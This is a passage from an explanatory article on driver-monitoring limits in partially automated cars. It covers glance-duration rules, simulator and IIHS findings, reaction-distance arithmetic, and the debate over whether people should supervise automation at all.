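The San Antonio crash exposed a gap in rules that count only single glances, and the Euro NCAP limit closes it. Under this limit, a driver who looked up for 0.2 seconds after every 4.9 seconds of looking away would get a warning after 10.4 seconds. The limit would also have triggered a warning for the Ford driver in that crash, but he had already received two in the half-minute before the crash and might not have responded to a third.

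### What a five-second glance can miss

Even a driver who obeys both limits can miss a sudden hazard. In the Munich simulator, the silent failure became visible 5.8 seconds before impact for a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour. If a driver began a five-second glance away at that moment, the first warning would come 0.8 seconds before impact, with the car less than 7 metres from the barrier.

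If the driver needs one second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car travels 8.3 metres before the brakes come on and another 4.3 metres before it stops. The driver therefore has to look up at least 1.5 seconds before impact. A two-second glance would leave 3.8 seconds, which is ample.

At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers the same distance in 3.5 seconds, so it would hit the barrier before the driver had looked away long enough to trigger the warning.

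Such a coincidence is uncommon on any one occasion. If a driver looks away 20% of the time, always in five-second glances, and a hazard appears at a random moment under the conditions of the 30-kilometre-per-hour example, the driver will look up too late in about 3% of cases. The total time spent looking away is a poor guide to this risk, because the driver would always look up in time if the same 20% were split into two-second glances.

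Nkusi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest that monitoring systems also track how many glances exceed a shorter limit, such as one second. They would let the monitoring limits change with the driver's behaviour, and would rather have cars warn too often about possible system limits than leave drivers to discover them. They have not tested these changes. In their experiment, three of 45 drivers crashed although the car enforced both limits. The limits therefore do not prevent every crash, but the experiment had no group without monitoring, so it is unknown how many crashes they prevented.

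Drivers may also start to ignore warnings if they come more often, as people do with frequent false alarms in recognition tasks, but Llaneras and colleagues saw no sign of this on the road.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers can learn to respond to a reminder without becoming more attentive. In the IIHS study, for example, new Autopilot users learned when they needed to touch the wheel, so fewer of their reminders escalated. A carmaker that counted only escalated reminders would see this as a clear improvement.

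A gaze-based system is harder to satisfy out of habit because drivers have to look up. But they can still learn to look up just before the time limit, and glances as brief as the San Antonio driver's may be too short to take in what is ahead.

IIHS also rates the safeguards that carmakers build into partial automation. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings are based on how well each system's design meets the institute's criteria, such as those for monitoring drivers and escalating reminders, and not on how often people crash while using the system.

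### Should people supervise at all?

Better safeguards make sense only if people can supervise the automation and take over from it. Seppelt and Victor, who worked at a human-factors consultancy and at Volvo, describe two options. One is to accept Levels 2 and 3 as defined and design the best possible cars within them. The other is to drop Level 3 and offer only two kinds of driving. In "shared driving", the driver understands that they are responsible and in control. In "delegated driving", nobody expects the driver to act as a backup.

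Practice helped people with their first takeover, and continuous feedback led drivers to step in earlier. Cameras also detect long glances away from the road, which a steering-wheel sensor cannot. Those who favour better supervision can cite these results and attribute the crashes investigated so far more to weak safeguards, such as Uber's and Ford's, than to people.

The opposing argument is that a better car gives its driver less reason to watch. Drivers who rarely step in also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators. Reminders can get drivers to look at the road again, but the drivers must still notice a rare error and correct it within seconds, which some of the Munich drivers failed to do.

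How much this matters depends on whether supervision deteriorates faster than the car improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100,000 kilometres and its driver misses one in ten, so they crash once every million kilometres. If a better car makes a dangerous error only once every million kilometres and its driver misses half of them, they will crash once every two million kilometres, which is half as often even though the driver is much worse at supervising.

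But if the first driver had missed only one error in a hundred, that driver and car would have crashed once in ten million kilometres. The better car with the less attentive driver would then crash five times as often. No study described here has measured both rates for the same drivers as their car improved, so neither side can settle the argument with these figures.

The case against Level 3 is somewhat different, because its drivers are allowed to look away. They have to take over when asked, and they get better at this with practice. The objection is that they might not take over, because they could fall asleep, as half the participants did in one simulator study of repeated use. The car would therefore have to be able to reach safety alone, and a car that can do that no longer needs the driver as a backup.

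Delegated driving therefore requires a much more capable car, since it has to handle every conflict on the roads where it operates. Shared driving requires more effort from the driver and provides less of the comfort that people buy automation for. Some researchers would go further and reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in when needed. They argue that people notice hazards better while they are driving, and that a computer does not get bored while it waits.
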